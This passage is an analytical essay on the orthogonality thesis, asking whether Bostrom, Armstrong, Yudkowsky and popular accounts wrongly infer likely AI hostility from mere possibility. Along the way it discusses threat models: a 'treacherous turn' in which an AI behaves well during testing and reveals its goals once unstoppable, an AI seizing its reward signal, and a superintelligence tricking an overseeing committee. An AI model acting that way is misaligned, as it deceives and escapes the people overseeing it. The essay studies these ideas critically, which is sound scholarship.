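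His other answer is the treacherous turn. A hostile AI that was clever enough would behave well during testing, because good behaviour would get it released, and would show its real goals only when people could no longer stop it. Suppose he is right that friendly and hostile AIs would be about equally likely to pass the tests. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of hostility after passing = odds before × P(passing, if hostile) / P(passing, if friendly)

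The last fraction is then close to one, so the odds hardly change. Someone who already thought the AI was probably hostile should not feel reassured, and anyone who thought it was probably friendly has no new reason to worry. The treacherous turn explains why tests might fail to detect bad goals, but it can't show that bad goals were likely. Bostrom needs perverse instantiation or the difficulty of specifying human values to show that.

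### Two readings of one paragraph

Belrose and one of her critics disagreed about the paragraph that contains steps 2 to 4. Bostrom begins it by saying that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, concern for others and humility. He allows that deliberate effort might produce one that does, but says it is no less possible, "and in fact technically a lot easier", to build one that values nothing except the digits of pi. In the next sentence, which begins "This suggests", he concludes that "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may end up with a "random or reductionistic" goal. The 2012 paper has nearly the same paragraph, but without that last sentence.

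Belrose discussed the book in a video with Lance Bush, a psychologist and philosopher. In the video's comments, she said the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8 is that Bostrom inferred probability from possibility. She argued that he would otherwise have had little need to mention such a weak thesis. She considered this damning because the book had changed many people's careers, including her own.

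A commenter replied that Bostrom makes two separate points in the paragraph. The first is that things won't necessarily be fine, as some people had assumed they would be. The second is that simple goals are technically easier and therefore more likely. The commenter thought the claim about ease was wrong and expected Bostrom's arguments for it to be weak, at least in hindsight. If the claim is wrong, though, Bostrom's mistake was a false premise rather than a fallacy.

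The wording supports the commenter. Bostrom's conclusion is about what may happen "absent a special effort", and effort is relevant only because one of the two outcomes is harder to achieve. Without the claim that one outcome is easier, the paragraph would show only that the first superintelligence could have a worthless goal, and Bostrom would have no basis for calling this the default.

Belrose is also wrong that the orthogonality thesis would then be unnecessary. Someone who believes that great intelligence always brings benevolence will expect any superintelligence to abandon the goal of calculating pi, however easy that goal was to install. Bostrom needs the thesis to answer this person before the claim about ease can matter.

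Still, Bostrom made the misreading easy. At the start of chapter 8, he lists the argument's ingredients as first-mover advantage, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and leaves out the claim about ease. He also opens the chapter by saying that he has found the link between intelligence and final values to be "extremely loose". But in chapter 7 he had argued only that almost any combination of the two is possible, which is compatible with a tight link in practice.

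Bostrom's word "random" is also a problem. If simple goals are easier to install, we should expect simple goals, but a goal drawn at random from all possible goals would probably be enormously complicated. Bostrom may have meant only "arbitrary", but a reader who already has the counting argument in mind will take "random" as a reference to it.

Summaries by other people can easily omit the claim about ease, as Betz (2017) does in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. Betz maps the book's central argument as three premises supporting the conclusion that a superintelligence is likely to take control of all resources on Earth and so cause human extinction. The premises are that it would have the power to do so, that cognitive abilities are "largely independent from" final goals and don't determine them, and that superintelligent systems would probably all seek resources. Betz also merges the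 independence claim with the possibility claim, and he needs the independence claim, which is stronger, because the mere possibility of a bad goal could not make a takeover likely. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's own list of ingredients will end up with a similar argument, which is open to Belrose's objection.

A 2024 Quillette magazine article explains "orthogonal to" as at odds with humanity's goals. It summarises Bostrom's view of the default outcome as "(very likely) doom", but Bostrom had called catastrophe *a* plausible default outcome.

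In a motte-and-bailey, the proponent never defends the bold claim on its own terms. Bostrom does defend his conclusion that way, in the same paragraph and for much of the chapter that follows, so the charge fails against the book. The commenter reached a similar verdict, but added that Bostrom should have named the fallacy and disowned it, and that he is partly to blame for being misunderstood.

### Are simple goals easier to build in?

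Bostrom's step from possible to plausible depends on his claim that simple goals are easier to build into an AI, and doubts about that claim predate the rise of large language models. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argued that even "maximize paperclips" is far from simple. It is unclear whether the goal covers staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips too flimsy to use, or clips in a computer simulation. An object might also not count as a paperclip if it could never hold paper because the machine had already turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximizer is much less threatening.

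Petersen concludes that programmers can't write out any complex final goal in advance, whether humane or not, so an AI would have to learn it. This seems impossible at first, because the AI would need some standard to judge one final goal better than another, and that standard would then appear to be its real final goal. Without a standard, it would only be swapping one goal for another arbitrarily.

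Petersen argues that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by seeking coherence among all its beliefs and aims, as people do when they work out what they really want. He thinks this leaves room for ethical reasoning and makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. He admits that coherence may not be enough, since a perfectly consistent tyrant could want to maximize suffering, so he also relies on further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold.

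His objection works better against the paperclip example than against the one Bostrom uses in the disputed paragraph, which is calculating digits of pi. Programmers can state that goal exactly. But stating a goal exactly is only part of building a general intelligence that pursues it. A system trained only to produce digits of pi would probably become a very good calculator. It would have little occasion to learn about people, politics or engineering, and it couldn't take over the world without that knowledge.

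Developers have built the most general systems so far differently. They first train a model to predict an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text, then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback. Nobody has to define happiness in basic mathematical operations, because the model learns the concept from how people write about it. Customers also want to buy helpful assistants. For systems of this kind, a single-minded calculator of pi is not the easy option, so Bostrom's claim about ease has held up poorly as he stated it. He said that meaningless goals would be easier both to code and for an AI to learn, and this counts against both claims.

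Belrose has argued that the book mostly assumed people would program values by hand. Others replied that Bostrom also discusses how an AI might learn values, and she acknowledged this. People also dispute whether training on human text gives a model good final goals or only a good understanding of them. Bostrom's reply about the AI that understands what we meant applies here too, since a model could represent human values accurately without being motivated by them.

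A revised version of the claim might hold. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that learns from rewards, a method that developers also use on language models. He says that the goal of maximizing future reward is easy to specify in code, and that a powerful enough AI could achieve it by seizing control of the reward signal. The simple goal to worry about would then be scoring well on whatever the developers measure. That goal is more realistic than calculating digits of pi, but we would need experiments, rather than the orthogonality thesis, to find out whether training tends to produce it.

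Two interviews from 2026 are advertised as covering different topics. The headline of Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) is that leading models are beginning to think strategically and to become situationally aware, meaning roughly that they can recognise their circumstances. A model would need both abilities to carry out a treacherous turn, but having them doesn't show what its goals are. According to the description of *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, Bostrom believes that we should keep building AI even at the risk of annihilation. It would be strange for him to advise this if he thought that harmful goals were almost certain.

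### Armstrong's defence of the thesis

Cooper's other main example is Armstrong, who was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. In a note at the start of an early draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that he wanted to answer people who say that a very smart AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would count the paper a success if it forced them to argue for this view instead of assuming it. In the published version, he cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being.

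*General purpose intelligence* argues in three stages. Armstrong starts with agents that could exist in theory, such as AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to maximize any reward signal it receives. Since a reward signal can represent any measurable goal, an AIXI could pursue any such goal with the greatest possible skill. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent like it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve the same goal. If the design would work, such a machine is possible, even though the agent that designed it could not exist.

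Armstrong next considers AIs about as capable as a person, relying partly on the variety of human beings. If anyone has ever had a particular goal, an AI could have it too, because engineers could in principle copy that person's brain and then alter the copy. Armstrong suggests taking a mind like that of a charity worker who devotes her life to saving strangers in distant countries, and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He also points out that a person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar arrangement into one system, with a simple component that checks progress towards the goal and punishes the clever component for falling short.

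For superhuman AI, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Engineers could attach it to an ordinary AI with some goal G, and the combined system would pursue G with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence can have goal G must therefore deny that an oracle could be built. Armstrong also considers a committee of human-level AIs that watches over a superintelligence and keeps it working towards G. He concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is capable enough to trick any committee.

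All three stages are about what could exist or what someone could build. For AIs that people could make, Armstrong claims only to have made this possibility more likely, not to have proved it. He defends only the weaker thesis about "extremely little constraint" for those AIs. Cooper took this to suggest that all goals are about equally likely, but Byrnes rejected that reading.

The draft settles the matter in Byrnes's favour. It says that we could construct human-level AIs with more or less any final goals, whereas the published *General purpose intelligence* says that there is extremely little constraint on the goals of such AIs. Both are claims about what designers could do, and Armstrong made the published one more cautious. In a short section on what this means in practice, which neither Cooper's essay nor Byrnes's reply mentions, the published paper also plainly rejects the idea that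 an AI's goals will be like a random draw. Armstrong says there that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific goals in mind, and that its methods will probably focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". He writes that the thesis is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

Cooper could have found better evidence in the paper's first paragraphs, which Armstrong added after the draft. Armstrong lists famous scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Charles Darwin) to vindictive (Isaac Newton) and, in a few cases, murderous. He says this hints that intelligence doesn't strongly affect people's ethics, and that the two seem "orthogonal", which he explains as varying independently to some extent. This is a statistical claim about real people, and the examples are weak evidence for it, since a handful can't reveal a correlation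 or rule one out. The passage also introduces "orthogonal" in the sense that Cooper thinks misleads readers, several pages before Armstrong starts arguing for something else.

Armstrong's arguments also do little to support a prediction of disaster. If engineers could build a superintelligence with more or less any goal, they could build one that cares about people. His oracle answers questions honestly, and his committee keeps a superintelligence under control. He even says that rejecting the thesis would require assuming that nobody could ever think of a way to control such a machine. A pessimist who expects every attempt at control to fail can still accept that machines with any goal are possible, but must reject some of Armstrong's arguments for that claim.

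## Did Yudkowsky argue from possible to likely?

The charge is easier to bring against Yudkowsky than against Bostrom or Armstrong, because he openly predicts catastrophe. He has also written the most careful account of what the orthogonality thesis leaves out. If he had defended only that careful version of the thesis and drawn his prediction from it, he would be guilty of what Cooper describes. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he makes one inference that his premises don't support. But he then gives separate reasons for expecting things to go wrong, and his prediction depends on those.

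### The Arbital article

Yudkowsky is the main author of Arbital's article on the thesis. He calls the thesis "a statement about computer science", by which he means a claim about what kinds of mind are possible. The possible designs include both an AI that makes paperclips and a nice one, but he writes that the thesis does not cover whether a human researcher would want to build either.

He adds that the thesis need not hold for every kind of AI. It requires only that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal in the whole space of designs. For example, AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of AIXI, can care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but nobody could easily adapt it to care about making huge diamonds in the outside world. The thesis alone therefore doesn't support any conclusion about the goals of language models or any other particular kind of system.

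According to Yudkowsky, the thesis matters for policy because it supports two further statements, that it is possible to build a nice AI and that it is possible to fail in the attempt, in which case the AI won't "automatically decide to be nice instead". Both are claims about what is possible rather than forecasts. The first is good news, but it might not hold if the thesis were false. For example, powerful AIs might be able to keep only certain goals when they reflect on them, and human-friendly goals might not be among these. The article reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes this possibility seriously, though he doesn't think it the most likely.

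The article is weaker in its choice of opposing views. Yudkowsky contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" views, such as the claim that an AI built to make paperclips would find this goal stupid and come to value all sapient life. A single coherent counterexample refutes that claim. But many sceptics hold the milder view that the AIs people actually build will tend to have decent goals, and readers who see the extreme view refuted may assume that the milder one has been refuted too. A commenter on Arbital complained that the article gave arguments only for the thesis and mentioned no alternative except inevitability. Cooper later made a similar complaint about Armstrong.

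### The size of the space of minds

The article's first argument resembles Bostrom's picture of a space of all possible minds, in which humans occupy a tiny part. Yudkowsky says the rest of the space includes minds with almost any kind of goal. He also adds a number to the point he made to Geraschenko. If minds take a million bits to describe, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and so that many chances for at least one to have any given property.

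The word "chances" makes it easy to mistake this for an estimate of how likely an AI is to have the property. It concerns only whether at least one mind has it. Suppose that each of N minds independently has a probability p of wanting paperclips above all else. Then:

P(at least one wants paperclips) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If p is one in a trillion and N is 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, this probability is almost exactly one, and we should expect about 10<sup>301,018</sup> such minds. But a mind picked blindly would still have only a one in a trillion chance of being one of them. The calculation is also generous in treating minds as independent trials, since Geraschenko's example of the integers showed that a large number of cases doesn't always help. Even if we knew the share of minds with some goal, we wouldn't know what to expect from engineers, because they don't pick blindly.

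Yudkowsky admits that the argument is "exceptionally generic", because it would work for any property of a mind. He recommends it mainly as a cure for thinking of an AI as a strange new kind of person. Some unfinished notes in the Arbital version contain a larger concession. They discuss the objection that the same reasoning would prove that some minds think 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps some do, but such minds might be weak, defective, or "unlikely to occur in the actual real world". According to the notes, the size of the space of possible minds supports "at best" an "ultraweak" version of the thesis for anyone who doesn't already accept it. This is close to Cooper's point, although it appears a long way below the argument it qualifies.

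A reader could still take the argument to be about likelihood. Yudkowsky says that "AI" really refers to "the entire design space of possibilities outside the human". A reader could easily move from this to a counting argument, in which building an AI is like drawing from that space, and the result will probably be alien to us because nearly all of the space is. Yudkowsky doesn't say this. He wants to undermine the intuition that AIs "will" want anything in particular, which should trouble people who are sure that AIs will be hostile as much as people who are sure that they will be kind. But he doesn't warn against the counting argument there.

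The unfinished notes also make a more practical claim, called "implementation dependence", which is that the methods people could realistically use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that don't. The notes describe this as the core of the argument that solving the alignment problem is "necessary and possible". The claim covers only the minds we could build, rather than all possible minds, but it is still about what could happen. It implies that some methods would produce AIs that don't share our values, but not that the usual methods would.

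### The exchange with Caplan

In March 2016, Caplan challenged people who lie awake over one possible disaster to explain why they aren't equally frightened of others. He thought unfriendly AI was one of several unlikely disasters. Yudkowsky, in *So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition*, replied by asking which of four statements Caplan denied. In shortened form, they are:

1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, roughly one with a short description, so AIs are "not automatically nice". Moral internalism, here the view that understanding what is right makes any agent want to do it, is false.
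2. Because of instrumental convergence, a paperclip maximizer could hurt you without hating you. It would also hide its intentions until it was nearly certain of winning.
3. AIs might become more capable very quickly, or end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. Together, these points make unfriendly AI a critical problem to be solved. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't be nice automatically, it "by default does things we regard as harmful", and it could become very intelligent and powerful.

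In *So Far: My Response on Unfriendly AI*, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and assumed that the rest of point 1, which he found "jargony", meant much the same. He accepted point 2. He rejected point 3 "at least in spirit", siding with the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about whether AI would improve explosively. He said that there is, in the literal sense, a "possibility" of rapid improvement in every scenario, and wished that Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

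Caplan also rejected point 4. He called "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", because no creature, group or species, including humanity, is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky would need a different first premise for the conclusion to follow, and suggested one, numbered 1′, that there is "a non-trivial chance" of AIs "being dangerously un-nice".

This is very nearly the likelihood claim, and Caplan had identified the gap six years before Cooper's essay. He thought 1′ plausible, but only because many governments would create un-nice AIs on purpose. That scared him no more than un-nice governments already did. He was even a little less worried with AIs playing a greater role, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

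Point 3, that an AI might have no equals, weakens his comparison with humanity, because people who aren't nice can usually be restrained by others of roughly equal strength. But a lack of equals affects only how much damage an un-nice AI could do, and Caplan was asking how likely an AI is to be un-nice.

Several of Caplan's readers tried to fill the gap. One said Caplan had accepted point 2 too quickly, because it seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident. Point 2 does help, since it means that an AI could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile goal, but how often such accidents would happen depends on how developers set goals. Another reader said that every large program ever written has had bugs, and that repairing the ones he had worked on always required restoring something from a backup, which the universe doesn't have. This argument does address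 likelihood, and it doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis, but most bugs make a program fail rather than competently pursue a new goal.

A third reader gave each of Yudkowsky's four points a 50% chance of being true, multiplied the chances to get about 6%, and concluded that we have "probably got nothing to worry about". But a 6% chance of a world-destroying superintelligence is surely "non-trivial", so this estimate supports 1′.

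Yudkowsky answered Caplan in the comments on 30 March, writing that "'possibility' doesn't mean anything and only probabilities matter". He was replying to the complaint about point 3, though out of context the remark sounds like an admission that the orthogonality thesis is useless. On timing, he refused to name a year for AGI, but judged from his own behaviour that he was planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He also said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI had passed an unrestricted test of human abilities.

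All the same, the principle applies to point 1 as well. If only probabilities matter, then the fact that AIs aren't automatically nice matters only insofar as it helps to show that they have some substantial chance of being dangerous. Yudkowsky ended his comment by asking Caplan why he wasn't worried about 1′, and suggested three possible answers:

- A paperclip maximizer would not be dangerous, even if it were smarter than us.
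- A paperclip maximizer of about human intelligence would not be dangerous, and none would become much smarter than humans.
- AGIs as un-nice as a paperclip maximizer are improbable, unless governments create them on purpose.

Caplan had already more or less said the third, and it is the main point of disagreement. Yudkowsky was willing to argue about 1′, but he gave no argument for it in this comment.

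### What "by default" means

Whether points 1 to 4 slide from possible to likely depends on what "by default" means, and commenters on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* disagreed about that. One used it for what would happen if people kept developing AI as usual, with no concerted effort to prevent a catastrophe. Another took "not aligned by default" to mean that a random AI would probably not be aligned. A third called the phrase "murky" and pointed out that things might well turn out fine simply because developers don't build AIs that pursue a goal without limit, and that someone could call this the default too.

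If Yudkowsky meant a random AI, points 1 and 2 provide much of the support he needs, because an agent with almost any goal would have some reason to seize resources. But then he is using the counting argument, and nobody is going to build a random AI. If he meant an AI developed under business as usual, the claim is relevant, but he hasn't yet supported it, because points 1 to 3 imply only that intelligence doesn't guarantee niceness. Ordinary developers might still produce nice AIs, since they want customers to like their products and don't want to die. A critic in the thread borrowed an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that people could in principle give cars any goals, but this has almost no bearing on what goals cars will have in the real world.

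As worded, point 4 does slide from "not automatically nice", which appears in point 1, to "by default does things we regard as harmful", which is new. Yudkowsky concludes in point 4 that there is a problem to be solved. The slide would be serious if he had instead stopped there and forecast disaster. A pile of steel won't become a bridge if everyone leaves it alone, but nobody infers from this that bridges will probably collapse. Immediately afterwards, Yudkowsky introduces "further reasons" why the problem might be hard, rather than one that people could "handle straightforwardly with a moderate effort". By his own account, points 1 to 4 leave open whether a moderate effort would be enough.

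The critic in the thread quoted points 1 to 4 in full and objected that they show only that AI systems will not necessarily be aligned, not whether aligning them is likely or easy. Someone replied that the passage was an excerpt and quoted the sentence about further reasons, and the critic answered, "i hadn't seen that". But the critic later repeated the charge elsewhere in the thread, saying that Yudkowsky had appealed to an argument with "zero bearing" on whether alignment will be hard.

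The critic also doubted that the thesis was worth putting to Caplan, because no sane person would think it logically impossible for an AI to be misaligned. A defender said that Yudkowsky leads with the thesis to show that common human intuitions don't help here. Caplan granted the point at once. But Yudkowsky had asked which premise Caplan denied, and that required listing premises he might accept.

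### The further reasons

Yudkowsky gives four further reasons, labelled A to D, and explains the first three by comparison with other kinds of engineering:

- **A: Rockets.** A launch subjects a rocket to far greater stresses than a bridge has to bear, so the methods people use for bridges aren't careful enough. Superhuman intelligence would put similar stresses on ordinary machine learning methods.
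- **B: Space probes.** A probe to Neptune has to work the first time. Engineers can send it a software patch, but only if its antenna still works. A superhuman AI with a faulty mechanism for correcting errors could likewise put itself beyond repair.
- **C: Cryptography.** If something goes wrong in an AI's design, a powerful intelligence may start looking for holes in the safety measures.
- **D: Incentives.** Developers can get today's systems working without solving these problems. Those who say they are aiming for AGI put less effort into foreseeing technical failures than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

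These reasons supply what was missing from point 4. If ordinary methods would fail on a superhuman AI (A) and developers are on course to use them (D), then we should expect harm if nothing changes. B and C are reasons to think that even a serious effort could fail, and the result of the calculation about Bostrom's argument depended mostly on how often that would happen. None of the four reasons follows from the orthogonality thesis. The motte-and-bailey charge requires that no separate argument connect the modest claim to the bold one, and Yudkowsky provides one here.

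The argument isn't strong as it stands. The comparisons explain how alignment could be hard, but they are not evidence that it is. Caplan could resist B by rejecting point 3, because developers would have more time to notice and fix a fault if AI improved gradually. C describes how a first mistake could become much worse, but not how likely that mistake is. D is a judgement about developers in 2016, and developers could change.

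Yudkowsky's forecast is also much bolder than these reasons warrant. He says that if "nothing else changes", the straightforward extrapolation is a sphere of self-replicating probes expanding at nearly the speed of light from where the Earth used to be, and turning every galaxy they can reach into something of insignificant value. He says he has a causal model "strongly indicating" that the destruction of everything within our reach is the default outcome.

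He then lists surprises that could prove him wrong. People might start to talk and act very differently about the issue. Moral internalism, which he thinks is false, might be true. Making AI friendly might be far easier than it looks, or theories of safety developed for weaker machine learning systems might work for superhuman ones. He allows that something else might surprise him, and that it "wouldn't be extremely surprising" if things went well. Of the four possibilities he names, only the one about moral internalism would threaten the orthogonality thesis. The others concern people's behaviour and the difficulty of the engineering, so someone could accept the thesis and still think his forecast far too gloomy.

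### After 2016

Yudkowsky separated the two questions more clearly in 2018, when he discussed the thesis with the neuroscientist Sam Harris in *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, an episode of Harris's podcast. He mildly objected to Bostrom's word "orthogonality" because making a human smarter does affect what that human values. He said that some possible agents change their goals as they become more intelligent, which contradicts the independence claim, and that a paperclip maximizer isn't one of them.

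Harris tried to illustrate the orthogonality thesis with the example of a brilliant psychopath. Yudkowsky replied that this might not persuade someone who suspected that intelligence and values are correlated. Such a person could ask what the historical record shows, or whether the psychopath has a brain defect that a pill could fix. His reply shows that he understood that one possible case doesn't settle whether intelligence and values are correlated.

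In the same conversation, he said that Google's engineers would not be stupid enough to tell an AI to make paperclips. He fears that it is technically difficult to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep that goal, "and so what it does instead is something random". His claim about likelihood rests on this difficulty, and he needs the thesis only to explain why a very intelligent machine wouldn't correct its makers' mistake.

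The word "random" is still open to some of the same objection, however. Developers who fail to install the goal they want might get something close to it, just as an archer who misses the bullseye usually hits another part of the target. Whether a near miss would be disastrous is a further question. Yudkowsky used the same language when he recalled how he first came up with the paperclip example. Someone had said that we shouldn't stand in the way of beings smarter than us, because whatever they created would be worthwhile. He answered that he was worried an AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning that chance would settle what it valued. The example was a sound reply to the belief that smarter beings would inevitably be benevolent, but he was also using it to say what he feared would happen.

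By 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was treating the orthogonality thesis as a preliminary to his main argument. He noted that none of the effective altruism movement's major funders seemed to be "in denial about orthogonality or instrumental convergence", and told readers who didn't know the terms, or didn't see why the theses were true, to find a different introduction. He argued separately that alignment is "lethally difficult", and he and Nate Soares later made that case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

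### The dispute of 2023

In 2023, people on X argued about what the thesis had meant all along. Yudkowsky wrote that if a superintelligence can calculate which actions would fill a galaxy with paperclips, "you can just as easily have a superintelligence which does that thing". Belrose linked to his explanation when she called the thesis trivial, false or unintelligible. Yudkowsky was also accused of "rewriting history". If he had once used the thesis as a forecast and was now denying it, that would have been a public retreat to the motte.

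A LessWrong commenter summarised the thesis from things Yudkowsky wrote a decade earlier, then read his posts on X and rejected the accusation because he basically agreed with the summary. The summary was that an intelligence can have any goal and that most arbitrarily chosen goals are bad, so nobody should build a superintelligence with random goals and expect it to become good. The claim that most such goals are bad goes beyond the thesis and is also the first half of the counting argument. But the conclusion is only a warning about what would happen if someone built such a machine, not a prediction that anyone will.

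The Arbital article must have contained both the sentence about what researchers would want to build and the one about "at least one possible agent" by February 2018. In its revision history, every later edit with a recorded size added 61 characters or fewer, and both sentences are much longer than that. Yudkowsky had therefore published the main disclaimers at least five years before the dispute.

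In 2023 Yudkowsky changed one important sentence, which states the tractability version of the thesis. It had said that there is no extra difficulty in "creating" an intelligent agent to pursue a goal, and it now refers to "the existence of" an intelligent agent that pursues the goal. The change replaced 17 characters with 28, which matches the size of an edit he made on 19 November 2023. A critic could fairly have read the old wording as a claim about how hard a developer's job would be, and the new wording makes that reading much less natural. But Yudkowsky had already moved in this direction by February 2018, when he changed a related passage about "specifying" an agent to refer to the thinking the agent would have to do. The 2023 edit narrows a claim about difficulty, and neither wording is a claim about which goals AIs will probably have.

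These records don't rule out that he argued more carelessly elsewhere. One commenter accepted that people often use the thesis to suggest that misalignment is likely. The commenter couldn't recall Yudkowsky or Bostrom doing so without further argument, but wouldn't have been very surprised to find a case, particularly from Bostrom. Another complained that people have long used the thesis mainly as an argument for doom, and that its more hopeful implications get much less publicity. Yudkowsky's article does include one hopeful implication, that it is possible to build a nice AI, and puts it before the warning that people might fail.

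## Do popular accounts and their audiences turn the thesis into a prediction?

Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky each wrote that the thesis concerns what is possible, but many people who use the term have probably never read them. They learned it from a video, a forum thread or a two-sentence definition, and these are the people Cooper was most worried about. Some popular accounts do go from the possibility claim to a stronger one, and one reader of Cooper's essay had believed that the thesis was the main reason researchers worry about AI. Nobody knows how common this is. Cooper's evidence is a few quotations, one of which Cooper probably misattributes, and two polls with 29 answers in total.

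### Robert Miles's video

In one of his popular videos about AI safety, Robert Miles described an extremely powerful machine whose only goal was to collect stamps. Some viewers objected that such a machine would be stupid, because a truly intelligent system would have complex goals or choose its own. Others said that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral reasoning, so if it decided to kill us, that must be the right thing to do.

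Miles answers them in his video on the orthogonality thesis with Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", on which facts alone never imply that anyone ought to do anything. The fact that it is snowing doesn't imply that you should put on a coat unless you also ought to stay warm, or stay alive. Miles treats intelligence as skill at answering "is" questions, such as what would happen if the agent took a certain action, while the agent's goals supply the "ought". On this view, an action can be stupid relative to a goal, but a final goal can't be stupid, because there is no further goal to judge it against. The stamp collector could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate people into giving it stamps.

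In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper complains that Miles calls it a "mistake" to believe in some unspecified relationship between intelligence and goals, and that Miles thinks he can correct it just by stating the is-ought problem. This is a little unfair to Miles. His viewers thought intelligence guaranteed decent goals, not just that intelligent machines tend to have them, and one coherent example of an intelligent stamp collector is enough to refute a guarantee.

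But Miles goes further at the end of the video. After saying that it is possible to create a powerful intelligence that pursues any goal you can specify, he adds that "knowing an agent's level of intelligence doesn't tell you anything about its goals". This is the first half of the independence claim, and his argument doesn't support it. Snow doesn't logically imply that people wear coats, but anyone who sees snow through the window can predict that most people outside will be wearing coats. Intelligence could likewise be a good guide to the goals of the machines people build, even if no fact about intelligence implies any particular goal.

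Miles doesn't go on to claim that harmful goals are almost certain. He says that if we created a superintelligence and it decided to kill us, it would just mean that "we screwed up", so he regards a hostile AI as the result of a mistake by its makers. A motte-and-bailey charge would require him to rely on the bold claim about knowing an agent's intelligence, but he only states it, and nothing else in the video depends on it. Still, a viewer who remembers his closing summary better than his argument will come away with the independence claim.

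### The comment about a tiny target

Cooper later added three examples to the essay, calling them recent, prominent sources in the effective altruism movement that had read the thesis as a claim of independence. One is a forum comment, which Cooper attributes to Miles. Its author says we would need a specific reason to think that an AI's goals will come from "an extremely tiny section of an enormously broad space", and asks why, without one, we should "believe we will hit the target".

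Cooper probably attributes the comment to the wrong person. It comes from a September 2023 discussion of Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay against pausing AI development. The person who continues that side of the exchange posts as RobertM, and the profile under that name belongs to a software engineer at Lightcone Infrastructure who helps develop and run LessWrong. Cooper presumably took "RobertM" for an abbreviation of the presenter's name. The mistake matters because Cooper offers the comment as evidence of what prominent people think, and a popular presenter reaches far more people than someone replying in a long thread.

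The comment is more revealing than the video. Belrose had called the thesis a motte-and-bailey, in which people argue for a very weak claim and then act as if they had shown that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the systems we build. The commenter denied this, then immediately defended the thesis by making a forecast. Another participant, Arepo, replied, "you're using it as one right here!" and pointed out that Bostrom had said only that an artificial mind *need not* care about the things people care about, whereas the commenter was talking about probability.

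Arepo was right about the change of subject, but the commenter had also given reasons for the forecast. The commenter argued that animals' goals depend on the particular pressures their ancestors faced, so the kindness that evolution produced tells us little about AI. The commenter also said that developers don't know what goals would emerge in training a superintelligence and can't steer them. Belrose disagreed, arguing that developers are trying very hard to align their systems and that they train them on data full of human values. This is a dispute about training, which the orthogonality thesis can't settle. The comment is therefore a counting argument with an extra premise about developers' lack of control. The commenter never defined the thesis, though Cooper describes the comment as an explicit statement of what the thesis means.

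### MacAskill and Denkenberger

Cooper's most famous example is a passage from *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. As Cooper quotes it, MacAskill describes the scenario most closely associated with *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI designs better and better versions of itself and soon far surpasses humanity. He continues, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims."

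MacAskill could be summarising Bostrom here or speaking for himself. The word "would" suggests that he is still describing the scenario, but "almost certainly" sounds like his own assessment. If he is summarising, he overstates Bostrom, who wrote that the first superintelligence *may* have a worthless goal if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Cooper couldn't remember whether Bostrom had made the stronger claim, and thought the sentence was misleading either way.

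Even if MacAskill is speaking for himself, his claim is narrower than the independence claim because it covers one AI that improves itself very rapidly, not advanced AI in general. Aims can also differ from humanity's without being harmful, as a hospital's do, although a small difference might matter a great deal in something more powerful than all of humanity. The passage contains no inference from the orthogonality thesis, so a reader could conclude from it that misalignment is nearly certain in this scenario, but not that Bostrom's axes are the reason.

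The remaining example does cite Bostrom. David Denkenberger and three co-authors wrote a paper comparing the long-term cost-effectiveness of work on foods that could feed people after a global catastrophe with that of work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Cooper quotes them as writing that "the goals of the intelligence are essentially arbitrary", with a reference to Bostrom's essay.

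"Arbitrary" has two meanings. In mathematics, an arbitrary triangle is any triangle you like, and this sense is close to Bostrom's thesis. But an arbitrary decision is one made for no good reason, perhaps by tossing a coin, and in that sense an AI's goals would be something like a random draw. This bolder meaning is the more natural reading, because the co-authors wrote that the goals *are* arbitrary, while Bostrom argued only that they could be almost anything. Of Cooper's three additions, this is the clearest case of someone citing Bostrom for more than he defended. Even so, the paper's conclusions may not depend on the phrase. Comparing cost-effectiveness requires an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and even if goals were drawn at random, that estimate would require an assumption about what share of possible goals would be catastrophic.

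### Definitions in circulation

People who look up the thesis can easily find the stronger wording. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry first defines it as the view that intelligence and motivation "are not mutually interdependent", which sounds like a claim about how they relate in practice. The next sentence is only about what an agent "could in principle" combine. The entry presents both sentences as the same view, so a reader has no reason to notice a difference.

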